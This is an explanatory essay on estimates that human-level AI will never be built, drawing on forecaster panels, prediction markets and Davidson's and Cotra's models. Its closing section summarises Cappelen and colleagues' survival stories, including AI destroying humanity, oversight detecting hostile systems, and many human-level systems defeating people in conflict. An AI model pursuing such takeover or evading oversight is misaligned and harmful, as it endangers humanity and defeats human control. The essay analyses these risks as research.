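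The average of 2164 leaves out the two forecasters who gave no year for 90%. In footnotes, both put the probability that AGI will ever arrive at between 80% and 90%. Their answers, together with the dates from the other six, put limits on each person's probability of never:

| Forecaster | Chance by 2100 | Year for a 90% chance | Implied probability of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 78% | None | 10–20% |
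| F3 | 87% | 2120 | 0–10% |
| F4 | 93% | 2088 | 0–7% |
| F5 | 91% | 2075 | 0–9% |
| F6 | 80% | None | 10–20% |
| F7 | 80% | 2250 | 0–10% |
| F8 | 70% | 2200 | 0–10% |
| F9 | 67% | 2250 | 0–10% |
| Average | 81% | 2164 (six answers) | 2.5–12% |

Samotsvety did not calculate the last column, but it follows from the published answers. On average, the group gave a probability of about 19% to AGI arriving after 2100 or never. At most 12 percentage points of that can be for "never", which leaves at least 7 for arrival after 2100. F9 gave the highest probability to AGI not arriving by 2100, at 33%, but put most of that on arrival by 2250.

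Of the two forecasters who gave a ceiling, F1 cited catastrophes from which humanity does not recover and called the estimate very uncertain. F6 cited existential risks other than misaligned AI, and added that more advanced AI could increase those risks, for example through its use in the command of nuclear weapons. Neither mentioned a scientific barrier. If catastrophes account for all of their doubt about eventual arrival, the group's average probability of permanent technical failure can be no higher than 7%. Surveys that rule out major disruptions to science would not have captured either forecaster's reasons.

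Leaving out the two forecasters whose dates are missing also makes the 90% forecast look earlier. The median of the other six dates is 2160, but counting those two as later than everyone else moves it to 2225.

Eight people are a very small sample, and they may have joined the exercise because they already found AI important. Most had at least read Carlsmith's report on AI risk. Their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 also changed quickly, from 73% in their previous forecast to 81%. They attributed the rise partly to spending more time thinking and partly to using the latest systems. Samotsvety warns that its track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that were settled within a year.

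### What the first results show about accuracy

The 2022 tournament included short-range questions so that the institute could check its forecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the largest surprises concern AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

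| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
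| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters easily beat members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

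The LEAP panel may be making the same mistake about AI. The research group METR measures AI systems by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. When the panel's eighth wave opened, the longest tasks that any system completed 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the wave had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That left more than seven months for another system to exceed the forecasts.

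These errors are a good reason to suspect that the same forecasters' dates for AGI are too late, but a much weaker reason to lower the probability that it will never be built. In the earlier formula F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t), that probability is q, while underestimating the pace of progress makes G(t) wrong. A mathematical olympiad result can show that a barrier wasn't where someone had placed it without ruling out a barrier further on.

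The results also do not show whose long-range views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks. It did not compare accuracy with beliefs about whether AGI will arrive, but there is no obvious reason why that comparison would be more informative.

Estimates of small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. If the true probability that human-level AI will never be built is only a few percent, the form of the question might affect estimates more than respondents'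 knowledge of AI does.

The next group of tournament questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. If he has and is right, the probability of never drops to zero. If AGI has not arrived, a consistent forecaster should raise it according to the formula

new q = q / (1 − F(2030))

A forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that AGI will never be built should raise it if AGI has not arrived by 2030. Someone who had given AGI a 9% chance by then, as the tournament's AI experts did, should move to 22%, while someone who had given it a 1% chance, as the superforecasters did, should move to 20.2%. Even several decades without AGI would leave a lot of doubt about whether it will ever be built. On the rough curve from the LEAP panel, a forecaster who started at 10% and had seen no AGI by 2065 should have reached only 25%.

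## Prediction markets and open forecasting platforms

Almost anyone can forecast on Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi or Polymarket, whereas tournaments and panels choose their forecasters. None of these platforms appears to have a direct question on whether human-level AI will ever exist. The closest is a Manifold market on when researchers will agree that superintelligent AI exists, where traders priced "never" at 4% in February 2026. Metaculus forecasts of the arrival date put about 2% on all outcomes after 2199, including never. Both figures are weak evidence because forecasters on either platform have little incentive to estimate the chance of "never" accurately.

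### How a date question handles "never"

Metaculus is a forecasting website that awards points instead of money. When a question asks for a date, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of years, and Metaculus combines the answers into a community forecast. The upper end of the range is open, so a forecaster can put some probability beyond the last date.

The last date on the forecasting scale is December 24, 2199 in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and January 1, 2200 in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Someone who expects AI in 2250 and someone who thinks it impossible would both put all their probability after the last date. According to the instructions for *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*, a 2020 exercise in which people posted similar forecasts, probability above the last date "also includes 'never'".

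The two Metaculus questions set different tests. The weakly general system must pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the math SAT, solve a set of language comprehension problems and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* (Astral Codex Ten, *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21*, 2021). The other question requires a harder Turing test, high scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and enough robotics skill to assemble a detailed model car (Ånestrand, *Forecasting AGI*, 2025).

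| Question | Reading | Median date | Beyond the last date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First general AI | Metaculus, by February 2025 | April 2030 | 1.7% |
| First general AI | Metaculus, August 2025 | July 2032 | 1.4% |
| First general AI | Metaculus, February 2026 | April 2033 | Not available |
| First general AI | Metaculus, later in 2026 | November 2030 | Not available |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, July 2025 | May 2027 | 1.5% |
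| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, end of August 2025 | April 2027 | 2.3% |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, June 2026 | June 2028 | Not available |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, later in 2026 | September 2027 | Not available |

The median forecast date for the first general AI moved three years later and then most of the way back. These changes in expected timing don't show how likely forecasters think it is that general AI will never be built.

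Taken at face value, the last column limits the probability that human-level AI is never built to about 2%. If the 20% probability the LEAP panel left for after 2100 kept halving every 35 years, with none of it reserved for never, almost 3% would remain in 2200. The Metaculus forecasts therefore leave less probability after 2199 than this extrapolation, which assumes human-level AI will eventually be built.

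The share beyond the last date is also erratic. For weakly general AI, it rose from 1.5% to 2.3% in the summer of 2025, although the median date became two weeks earlier and only 11 more people had forecast. By the end of August it was higher than the latest reading for the harder target. One possible reason is that both questions require someone to test the system and announce the result. Some of the 2.3% could reflect the chance that researchers in 2040 will see no point in checking whether their system can play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

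A forecaster who wants a good score also has little reason to put probability beyond 2199. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will never arrive would honestly spread 90% over the years up to 2199 and leave 10% beyond them. Spreading the full 100% over those years instead makes the probability of each year 11% higher. Under any scoring rule that rewards probability on the correct date, this second forecast scores better if AI arrives by 2199. The honest forecast scores better only if AI has not arrived by then, and the forecaster will have died long before that is known. People who care about their scores during their lifetimes therefore have an incentive to report G(t), the timing if AI arrives, however likely they think it is that AI will never arrive.

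Many people on Metaculus evidently don't forecast only for points. The page for *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) links to a question about when the last human will die if an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300. Seventy-one people had answered it, though none of them can expect a reward for a correct date. Questions like this also carry no penalty for careless answers.

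### The questions that come closest

A 2026 Metaculus search for AGI returned a list of 22 questions, none of which asks whether AGI will ever exist or whether it will exist by 2100. Eleven begin "Five years after AGI", which assumes that AGI will arrive, and ask about topics such as employment, poverty and extinction. The words "if ever" appear in one question, about a national AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

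Manifold, where people trade with play money called mana, has a market, *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur*, on when most researchers will agree that a "superintelligent, fairly general AI" exists. In February 2026, its 146 traders gave 32% to "some year after 2040" and 4% to the option that researchers will never agree because such an AI "is not possible to create".

The wording of the 4% option covers only impossibility, but the market's creator told a trader that it also covered a future in which such an AI is possible but nobody ever builds it. Traders who read only the option were therefore betting on something different from those who also read the comments. Another trader asked how to distinguish "never" from "after 2040" if the market was still open in 2041, and suggested that a proof of impossibility might settle it. Such a proof would not help if the AI were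 possible but too difficult to build.

The 4% on "never" also deserves little weight because the same traders still had a combined 5.6% on 2023, 2024 and 2025, all of which were over. The rules allow a future survey to conclude that superintelligent AI had existed in one of those years. More likely, nobody found it worthwhile to correct such small prices, and the same could be true of the 4%.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question that closes in 2100, had only 23 traders in April 2026. Their prices implied an average arrival year of 2036. An average year can't include "never", because a single "never" would make it infinite. If the market counts "after 2100 or never" as 2100, each percentage point on that outcome adds about 0.74 years to the average. The traders could then have put at most about 14% on it, and only if they otherwise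 expected AI immediately.

By contrast, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* had 309 traders and a price of 3% in May 2026. Traders seem to prefer questions that will soon have an answer.

### What Kalshi and Polymarket list

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, use real money, and their AGI contracts end within a few years. The Information reported that prices on the two sites implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a copy of Kalshi's contract, shows April 2026 prices of 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030, the latest date listed.

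As Ånestrand points out in *Forecasting AGI*, OpenAI might announce AGI without having built it, to promote its technology. Another company could also build AGI first, in which case OpenAI might never make the announcement.

The Kalshi prices also show why short-term contracts can't be used to estimate the chance that AGI is never announced. Taken as probabilities, the prices imply that OpenAI has about a 13% chance of announcing AGI in each year from 2027 to 2029, if it hasn't already done so. If that rate continued, the chance of no announcement by 2100 would be roughly 1 in 30,000. But the same prices are consistent with a 56% chance that OpenAI never announces AGI. Traders who held these two views would agree on the odds through 2029, so they would have no reason to trade these contracts with each other.

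Kalshi can list much longer contracts. The Hugging Face dataset *kalshi scraper* includes a Kalshi contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099, priced at 11 cents in April 2026. That contract also settles if Musk dies first, so people who bet against the trip will probably collect well before 2099, while a bet against AGI has no comparable condition for settling early.

### Why the price of a long contract can stay wrong

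A contract on "never" has no date on which it could pay out, so anyone who wants to trade one has to choose a cutoff year. A Manifold question about whether the company would ever be worth $1 billion had this problem. Its author explained in an Astral Codex Ten comment thread that "ever" was mostly an exaggeration and that the answer would be "no" if the company still existed in 2031 and was worth less.

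A contract with a 2100 cutoff would measure only the probability that human-level AI has not been built by then, which includes the chance that it is built later. The contract would probably measure even this probability badly, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2100 if AGI has not arrived. At the end of 2026 it sells for 20 cents, but the true probability that it will pay is 30%. The buyer's expected gain is 50%, spread over 74 years:

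(0.30 / 0.20)^(1/74) − 1 ≈ 0.55% a year

A savings account paying 4% would turn the same 20 cents into $3.64 by the end of 2100, more than the $1 the contract pays if it wins. Even a buyer certain that AGI would not arrive would expect to earn only 2.2% a year. A buyer who wants 4% would pay at most 1.6 cents for a 30% chance of a dollar in 2100. The price could therefore stay at 20 cents for decades, even if every informed trader knew it was too low.

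Some people accept poor returns on a bet to make a point about the future. The Long Now Foundation runs Long Bets, a site for real-money bets on distant events. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* compares the available bets with investing in a stock index and concludes that the site is dysfunctional as a prediction market.

People who bet that AGI will arrive have to put up the other 80 cents, but they can collect as soon as it does, which tends to make the contract against AGI too cheap. Suppose the 70% chance of arrival all falls 25 years from now. A trader who wants a 4% return would value a bet that pays $1 if AGI arrives at about 26 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't at 1.6 cents. The two bets together cost $1, so neither is attractive. They would be equally unattractive if the bet against AGI cost about 6 cents, even though it has a 30% chance of winning.

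Studies of ordinary long-dated markets find an error that would instead raise the price of a 30% contract. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) summarizes a 2012 model by Antweiler in which both sides wait until the same date to be paid. At a price of 20 cents, a two-cent error offers an 11.1% return to someone betting on the event but only 2.5% to someone betting against it, who must tie up more money. More people take the cheaper side, which moves the price toward 50 cents. Page and Clemen found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 transactions on the exchange Intrade, where contracts on distant events were priced too high when the event was unlikely and too low when it was likely.

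Both effects would influence the price of a contract on "no AGI by 2100". Nobody could correct for them with a standard adjustment, because even the direction of the error would depend on when traders expected AGI.

### Bets that nobody can collect

The buyer of a 74-year contract also has to trust the platform to survive. If the platform had a 2% chance each year of closing without paying, it would have about a 22% chance of lasting until the end of 2100. That would reduce the expected payment in the example from 30 cents to less than 7, before considering interest.

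Traders using play money don't give up interest from a savings account, but mana they commit until 2100 is unavailable for questions that will settle next month. Play money also gives rich or well-informed outsiders less reason to correct a wrong price.

Winnings from a bet that AGI will arrive could be worthless if AGI kills everyone, or worth little if it makes goods so abundant that money hardly matters. Traders should therefore pay less for these bets than the probability of AGI suggests, which makes bets against AGI look more valuable. Suppose everyone puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 70% but thinks winnings would be useless in a quarter of those futures. Ignoring interest, a bet that pays $1 if AGI arrives is then worth 52.5 cents, and the opposite bet is worth 30 cents. If the two prices are scaled to add up to $1, "no AGI" would trade at about 36 cents, although everyone believes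 its probability is 30%.

In the Manifold market on researchers' agreement, one trader wrote that someone who feared AI would wipe out humanity would do better to bet on "after 2040" than on the option for that outcome, because "after 2040" contains most of the futures in which people survive to collect. The price would then reflect which futures make winnings useful more than when AI will arrive. Commenting on Manifold's *When artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, what will be true?*, one trader likewise complained that many of the possible results would leave no Manifold or no users to pay. The creator replied that the market might never settle, but doubted that any of its answers implied the end of Manifold or its users.

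### What interest and shorter bets can fix

The simplest remedy is to pay interest on open positions, which Kalshi began doing in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. To test the effect, Maresca had language models trade in simulated markets that lasted either four days or two years, with and without interest. Maresca told the models how long each market would last and gave them the same information in both cases, so the difference between the short and long markets came from the length of the wait.

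Without interest, the longer wait moved prices only 0.72 percentage points further from the true probability, far less than the roughly 6 points Antweiler's model predicted. Paying interest removed about 83% of this loss of accuracy. It also raised the share of wealth traders put into the market from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the short market. Maresca concludes that earlier research may have overstated the problem. But the traders were language models, and two years is a short wait compared with 74. Money in a 4% account grows by about 8% in two years, but eighteenfold in 74.

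In the example, a platform that paid 4% interest would leave the buyer about 0.55% a year ahead of a savings account, with a 70% chance of losing the stake. A small difference in interest rates would cancel that gain. According to *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024), the brokerage Interactive Brokers pays half a percentage point less than the main American short-term interest rate on its event contracts, a difference nearly as large as the entire gain. People who could earn more in shares would correct the price only if the error were much larger.

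Manifold has instead lent traders back some of the mana they have tied up. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that this removes only part of the cost of tying up mana, because the loan is always smaller than the bet and comes after the trader has paid. Unlike loans, interest can make a fair bet worth holding. Neither helps if the platform closes or nobody can collect on the bet.

*Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes a chain of short markets, each paying out according to the price in the next. Someone who thought 20 cents was too low for "no AGI by 2100" could buy this year and collect next year's price. This greatly reduces the wait, but the profit depends on other traders changing their minds. If they keep making the same mistake, a trader who is right about 2100 earns nothing extra. Panel questions resolved by other panelists' opinions have the same weakness.

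Traders in the chain can profit from better forecasts of the coming year. Suppose the market's estimate of the chance of AGI next year is 4%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the price should rise from 20 cents to about 20.8. A trader who puts the chance at 3% expects to collect about 20.2 cents, a return of 1%. But a trader who disagrees only about the distant future, which is the disagreement that matters for "never", expects no profit unless others come to share that view.

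Another approach is to ask a series of factual questions, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2035 and then, if it hasn't, whether it will arrive by 2040. Each contract settles on what happened, and its buyers wait only five years. Multiplying the chances of no arrival in each period gives the chance of no arrival by the end of the series. But a trader today can get that short wait only with the first contract. A contract bought now on the 2090s would tie up money until the 2090s, and opening that market later would provide no price today.

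Over several decades, though, such a series could produce useful evidence. If the five-year probability kept falling while companies spent as much as ever on research, the decline would show that traders thought AI had run into a lasting obstacle. They would still need another way to judge whether it was permanent.

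## Forecasting models that reserve a probability for impossibility

A forecaster can also assign a starting probability to the hypothesis that human-level AI is impossible, and raise it for every year in which researchers fail to build it. Davidson (2021) did this for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He started from a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, and his central estimate was a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

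Davidson chose the 10% by intuition. The calculation shows that the long record of failure should change such a starting guess surprisingly little, unless the forecaster began by expecting quick success.

### How each year of failure counts

Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into it each year and that nobody has built AGI yet.

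In the simplest version, every calendar year is an attempt with a constant but unknown chance of success. Let 1/m be the chance that this person gives to success in the first year. Each failure suggests that the problem is harder than it seemed, so after k failures the chance for the next year falls to

1 / (m + k)

With m = 300, the chance starts at 1 in 300 and drops to 1 in 370 after 70 failures. The chance that the first n years all fail is the product of the yearly chances of failure:

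(m−1)/m × m/(m+1) × … × (m+n−2)/(m+n−1) = (m−1)/(m+n−1)

Each denominator cancels the numerator after it. The result shrinks toward zero as n grows, so this version implies that AGI will certainly arrive in the end, as AI Impacts' gamma curves do. Davidson therefore adds the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, which gives his forecast the same form as a cure model. If that hypothesis starts with weight w, its weight after n failures is

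w / (w + (1 − w) × (m−1)/(m+n−1))

Davidson's own figures stop at 2020. Applying his formula to the 70 years from 1957 to 2026 gives the following:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of 70 failures if AGI is possible | Weight on "impossible", starting at 10% | Weight on "impossible", starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | 11% | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 81% | 12% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 59% | 16% | 30% |
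| 1 in 10 | 11% | 49% | 69% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.4% | 89% | 95% |

The failure to build AGI so far is evidence that it is impossible only to the extent that a forecaster expected success by now. A forecaster who gave AGI a 1 in 300 chance of arriving in the first year gave it only a 19% chance of arriving in the first 70, so its absence is not very surprising. It would take about 2,400 years of failure to raise this forecaster's probability that AGI is impossible from 10% to 50%. If the first-year chance was instead 1 in 2, the forecaster was almost certain that AGI would have arrived by now and has to conclude that some assumption was badly wrong.

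The choice of m therefore matters far more than the record, which is weak evidence about what m should be. Davidson calculates that someone who began with equal confidence in 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 should by 2020 have had 39% confidence in the first and 61% in the second.

### Where the first-year chance comes from

The bottom row of the table is Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for predicting an event when all one knows is how often it has happened. For AGI, it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson rejects it because it is common knowledge that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast.

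He looks instead at how long comparable achievements took. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop. In 1930, for example, physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. He thinks we should give such a goal at least a 5% chance of success in its first 50 years, which requires a first-year chance of about 1 in 1,000 or more. Technologies that transform work and society are much rarer. He counts two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and infers a first-year chance of no more than 1 in 100. His preferred figure is 1 in 300, though he says others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

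In a summary published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson acknowledges "a selection bias" in his examples of scientific success. In forecasts of when AGI will arrive, this bias makes it look somewhat easier to build than it may be. The bias is a more serious problem for estimates of whether AGI will never be built, because a list of achieved goals contains no permanent failures. Estimating how often ambitious research fails permanently would require a list of all the goals that scientific fields set, including those they didn't reach. Davidson proposes research of this kind, including a test of how his method would have handled the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most.

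### Where the 10% comes from

Without such a list, Davidson had to choose the weight on impossibility by judgment. He used 10% for his central and high estimates and 20% for his low one. He kept it fairly small because most experts consider AGI feasible in principle and because human beings show that a generally intelligent system can exist. He would give impossibility a much higher initial weight for turning lead into gold by alchemy.

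The human example is a strong argument against impossibility in principle but a weaker one against permanent failure.

Davidson's "AGI is impossible" category also includes cases where AGI is possible but extremely difficult. He considers the view that AGI requires so many independent breakthroughs that a century of work has a negligible chance of producing it. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in this view but reasonable to give it some weight, so he increases the weight on "AGI is impossible". Part of the 10% therefore covers futures in which AGI arrives after many centuries, and the probability that it never arrives is less than 10%.

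Davidson also uses the updating formula in reverse. With a first-year chance of 1 in 10, a 20% weight on impossibility would have grown to 67% by 2020. He finds that jump implausible and takes it as a strong reason to reject any first-year chance above 1 in 20. But the jump is implausible only to someone already fairly sure that AGI is possible. The formula doesn't settle the disagreement, because a skeptic could keep the optimistic first-year chance, accept the 67%, and argue that the field's early hopes were reasonable and their failure is evidence that AGI may be impossible.

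### Very late arrival can look like "never"

Davidson's central estimate leaves an 80% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2100, and about 65 of those 80 percentage points are for arrival after 2100. The rest is for impossibility. That probability started at 10%, and the failure to build AGI by 2020 raised it to roughly 12% to 15%, depending on how one measures research effort. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey on conscious machines, by contrast, researchers gave "never" about three-quarters of the probability that such machines would not arrive by 2100.

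In Davidson's model, how long after 2100 human-level AI might arrive depends on what counts as an attempt to build it. He measures attempts in three ways: by calendar years, by fixed percentage increases in the total work AI researchers have ever done, and by the computation used to develop the largest AI systems. The percentage increases come at a steady pace while the number of researchers grows steadily, but each takes longer than the last once that number levels off. His central estimate starts with 30% on each measure and 10% on impossibility.

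The next table gives the chance that AGI has still not arrived after various periods, as judged at the start of the research. Every column assumes that AGI is possible. In the second column, each failure lowers the next year's chance of success twice as fast as in the first. In the last two columns, the number of researchers grows at the stated rate until 2100 and then stays constant.

| Years of effort | Calendar years | Calendar years, faster decline | Researchers, 4.3% growth | Researchers, 12.9% growth |
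|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 71% | 67% | 40% |
| 600 | 33% | 45% | 58% | 34% |
| 2,500 | 11% | 24% | 54% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 12% | 51% | 32% |
| 80,000 | 0.4% | 4% | 46% | 30% |

All four curves eventually reach certainty, so each strictly implies a zero probability that AGI will never be built. But over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider, the difference between "possible" and "impossible" nearly disappears in the last two columns. A forecaster who measures effort by researchers could assign zero probability to impossibility and still see a one-third or one-half chance that nobody will have built AGI after 2,500 years of trying.

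Those two columns shouldn't carry much weight as forecasts. Growth of 12.9% a year until 2100 would produce about 360 million AI researchers, and Davidson assumes AI systems do not add to the number of effective researchers. He writes that he has no strong intuitions about probabilities so far ahead. Still, the table shows that the chance of a plateau lasting thousands of years could exceed his 10%.

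A forecaster who assumes several separate obstacles can be almost certain that AGI is not close while giving it a substantial chance within a century. Davidson calculates that if AGI still required three independent breakthroughs in 2020, each following Laplace's rule since 1956, the chance of solving all three would be only 0.8% by 2036 but 22% by 2120.

### The evidence that the model leaves out

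Davidson does not tell the person in isolation about AI systems' achievements, comparisons between those systems and the brain, estimates of progress toward AGI, or AI researchers' opinions about when it will be built. He also excludes claims about physical limits and theorems from computer science, the kind of evidence that could most directly show AGI to be impossible.

Davidson leaves all this out on purpose. Forecasts that start from the details of AI research require difficult judgments about which steps remain and how long they will take, and those judgments may be wrong. His model gives forecasters a starting point that doesn't depend on them, which they can adjust. Open Philanthropy's summary calls the exclusion a key limitation and says that for some people the missing evidence is "the most important evidence we have". Davidson does not present his results as his overall view of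 when AGI will arrive.

The exclusion has the odd effect that a year in which researchers come close to AGI counts as one failure, the same as a year in which they learn nothing. In the calendar-year version, with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, a starting weight of 10% on impossibility rises to 11.9% by the end of 2020 and 12.0% by the end of 2025, regardless of how much AI systems improved in those last five years.

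Davidson expected the missing evidence to lower his near-term forecasts, because the systems of 2020 were far from AGI. Assuming that AGI does not arrive by the end of 2025 lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. He thought the probabilities were more meaningful over longer periods, which is reasonable for arrival by 2100 because the state of AI in a single year matters less. But a longer period does not make the weight on impossibility more meaningful, because that weight is an input to the model and hardly changes.

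Critics could also object that AI research isn't a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. Davidson agrees, but argues that this matters less than the choice of inputs. When he modeled research as several steps that must be completed in order, the yearly chance of success was much lower at first, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the original model's. The results are similar because neither model includes information about how many steps remain. His comparison concerns how soon AGI might arrive, though, and in both models it is certain to arrive eventually unless the forecaster adds a separate probability that it is impossible.

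### Probability set aside in case the model is wrong

Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra also reserved 10% in her 2020 biological-anchors model, but her 10% means something different. She asked when an AI developer could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's guide to the model, she made six estimates of that amount, all based on the human brain or its evolution. The lowest, with a median of about 10^28 operations, starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. The highest, with a median of about 10^41, starts from the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history.

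Cotra gave these six estimates a combined weight of 90% and kept the other 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low. That would mean transformative AI needs more computation than she assumed, perhaps a great deal more, but not that it is impossible.

Her model gives transformative AI about a 78% chance by 2100. If the reserved 10% contributes nothing to that figure, the other 12 points of the remaining 22% come from cases in which one of her six estimates is right but the computation is still unaffordable in 2100. Those cases arise partly because she expected the price of computation to stop falling after about a millionfold drop, and spending on a single training run to stay below 1% of the largest economy's output. Limits like these can make the forecast probability level off even when no scientific barrier exists.

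Cotra thought the model underestimates the chance of transformative AI over long periods, because researchers will probably find routes to it other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Neither the 10% nor the full 22% is therefore an estimate of the chance that transformative AI will never be built. Both cover futures that don't fit the model's assumptions by 2100.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a model that makes even less allowance for human-level AI never being built. It forecasts when AI could replace the human programmers at a leading AI company, and later when it could match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a simplified version from 2026, one forecaster assumed that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a twentyfold speedup.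 The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. Because the gain keeps doubling, it eventually passes any threshold, so this version can't produce a forecast of "never". The full model uses a more complicated curve, but its designers chose one on which AI eventually masters every coding task because they considered the alternative unrealistic.

They also forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without bans or deliberate slowdowns. For one of the group's forecasters, the model gave nearly a 90% chance that AI could replace those programmers by January 2035. The forecaster thought this too confident and lowered it to 80%. The added doubt allows for whatever the model has missed, which could be something that delays such AI until 2040 or something that prevents it permanently.

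## What the estimates imply for a permanent technical plateau

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, describes a permanent technical plateau as one of four ways humanity could survive AI. Deriving the chance of such a plateau from expert estimates that human-level AI will never be built requires several assumptions. Under the ones used below, that chance ranges from under 1% to about 24%. Across that range, the chance that AI destroys humanity changes by less than six percentage points in one of the paper's main examples.

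### Four ways to survive

Their argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise can fail in two ways, which gives four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
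- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Destruction here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The horizon is a few thousand years, so a barrier that lasts only until 2300 does not count as a technical plateau.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. Let T be the chance of a technical plateau, and let C, A and O be the chances of a ban, alignment and oversight, each on the assumption that the routes before it have failed. Then

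P(destruction) = (1 − T) × (1 − C) × (1 − A) × (1 − O)

Cappelen and colleagues try this formula on five imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
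| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The philosophers chose the inputs to show how the formula behaves, and took none of them from a survey or a forecast. They reject only the strong optimist's inputs as inappropriate. A sixth person, the hesitant pessimist, gives each route between 5% and 25%. The philosophers put the resulting chance of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be about 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power. They conclude from these cases that the chance of destruction is significant, at least about 5%.

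### The case against a technical plateau

One argument for a technical plateau is that the concept of superintelligence makes no sense. Intelligence involves learning, reasoning, language, creativity and much else, and these may not combine into a single quantity. If so, "more intelligent than any human" might not describe anything. Cappelen and colleagues take this objection from a discussion by the philosopher David Chalmers and counter it with Nick Bostrom's point that a being that had ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster would clearly be superintelligent. The objection also does little to show that AI would be safe. A system that outdid people at designing viruses, breaking into computers and planning campaigns would be dangerous even if its skills didn't add up to one score.

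Their own case against a technical plateau has three parts:

1. Once AI reaches roughly human level, people can use it to improve AI. Each improvement then speeds up the next, which could lead to exponential growth.
2. AI could threaten humanity without superintelligence. Millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and many weapons could come into conflict with people and win.
3. AI seems to be on its way to human level. Researchers have found scaling laws that predict how much more accurate a model becomes with more computing power, and larger models have also gained new abilities abruptly.

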